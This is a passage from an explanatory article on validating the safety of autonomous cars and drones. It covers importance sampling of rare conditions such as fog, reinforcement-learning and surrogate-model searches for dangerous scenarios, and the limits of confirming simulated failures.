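| Dense fog | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 50 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 drives. If engineers drew situations in their natural proportions, they would expect only one failure in fog per 10,000 runs, far too few for a reliable estimate.

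However, a single failure in ordinary conditions would add 1.998 / 1,000, or about 0.2%, which is 20 times the whole estimate. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure show only that the rate in ordinary conditions is below 0.6%. The tests measure the contribution of fog well, but the engineers still need many more runs or miles in ordinary conditions. They also need to know p, because the contribution of fog doubles if fog makes up 0.2% of driving instead of 0.1%. And q must be above zero for every situation that could cause a failure.

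### Searching for failures

Fog is an obvious condition to test more often. To look for less obvious dangers, a search program can try variations of a test scenario, keep those that come closest to a crash and change them further.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the simulated drivers learned from the few critical ones, and used importance weights to recover the natural crash rate. They reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

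At that rate, a test that needs 275 million miles of ordinary driving would need 2,750 to 275,000 miles. But the speed-up applies to conflicts caused by other vehicles' movements. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* notes that most methods that create dangerous scenes produce paths or positions instead of camera images. They can show that a planner reacts badly to a car cutting in, but not that a detector misses the car in glare.

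Many newer methods speed up the search by training a small network, called a surrogate, to predict the simulator's result. Simulating one drone flight can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), while a surrogate can evaluate thousands of obstacle layouts in that time.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, used a surrogate to test PX4-Avoidance, a program that steers drones around obstacles using cameras. They used the missions and rules of an annual competition in which programs place obstacles so that a simulated drone flies too close to them. Each obstacle layout had two boxes, with ten numbers setting their sizes, positions and angles. The surrogate predicted how close the drone would come to a box, and they then ran the most promising layouts in the simulator.

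The surrogate learned from a single straight flight. To reuse it for a longer mission, Shrinah and colleagues rotated and shifted one segment of the route to match that flight. The table gives the results for three missions, with 300 simulated flights each:

| Mission | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Prediction error | Flights within 1.5 m of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 102 |
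| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 147 |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 126 |

The error was only 0.50 metres for the straight flight but larger in the missions where the drone crossed the obstacle area more than once, probably because the surrogate accounted for only one crossing. The surrogate can therefore also be subject to distribution shift.

Of the 900 flights, 375 (42%) came dangerously close to an obstacle, compared with about 10% of the 2,716 semi-random flights used to create the surrogate. Another 73 flights did not finish within the 500-second limit. The method would have placed first under the scoring rules of the 2024 and 2025 competitions and second under the 2026 rules.

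The two percentages overstate the saving because they leave out the flights used to train the surrogate. Of the 2,716 semi-random flights, 265 came dangerously close, and at that rate, finding 375 dangerous layouts would take about 3,840 flights. The surrogate method used 900 flights plus the 2,716 for training, or 3,616 in total. It saves much more if engineers reuse the surrogate for further missions.

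The 375 results also represent fewer than 375 different faults. The layouts varied widely, but many led to similar flight paths, so the same weakness may have caused many of the close approaches. A distance of less than 1.5 metres is a near miss and not necessarily a collision.

Shrinah and colleagues repeated selected flights three times in the simulator. Under the 2025 rules, 58 of 60 layouts still led to a dangerously close approach on average. Repeating the flights rules out most chance results but not errors in the simulator, which a search program can exploit as easily as errors in the drone's software.

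*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes an intermediate step for PX4 drones, running the drone's real hardware on simulated sensor data before it flies. This can reveal timing problems but not unrealistic images. The obstacle study does not report confirming its results in real flight. Engineers could rebuild some of the layouts with soft obstacles and fly through them. They should include layouts that the simulator rates as safe, because flying only those it rates as dangerous could expose its false alarms but not the dangers it misses.
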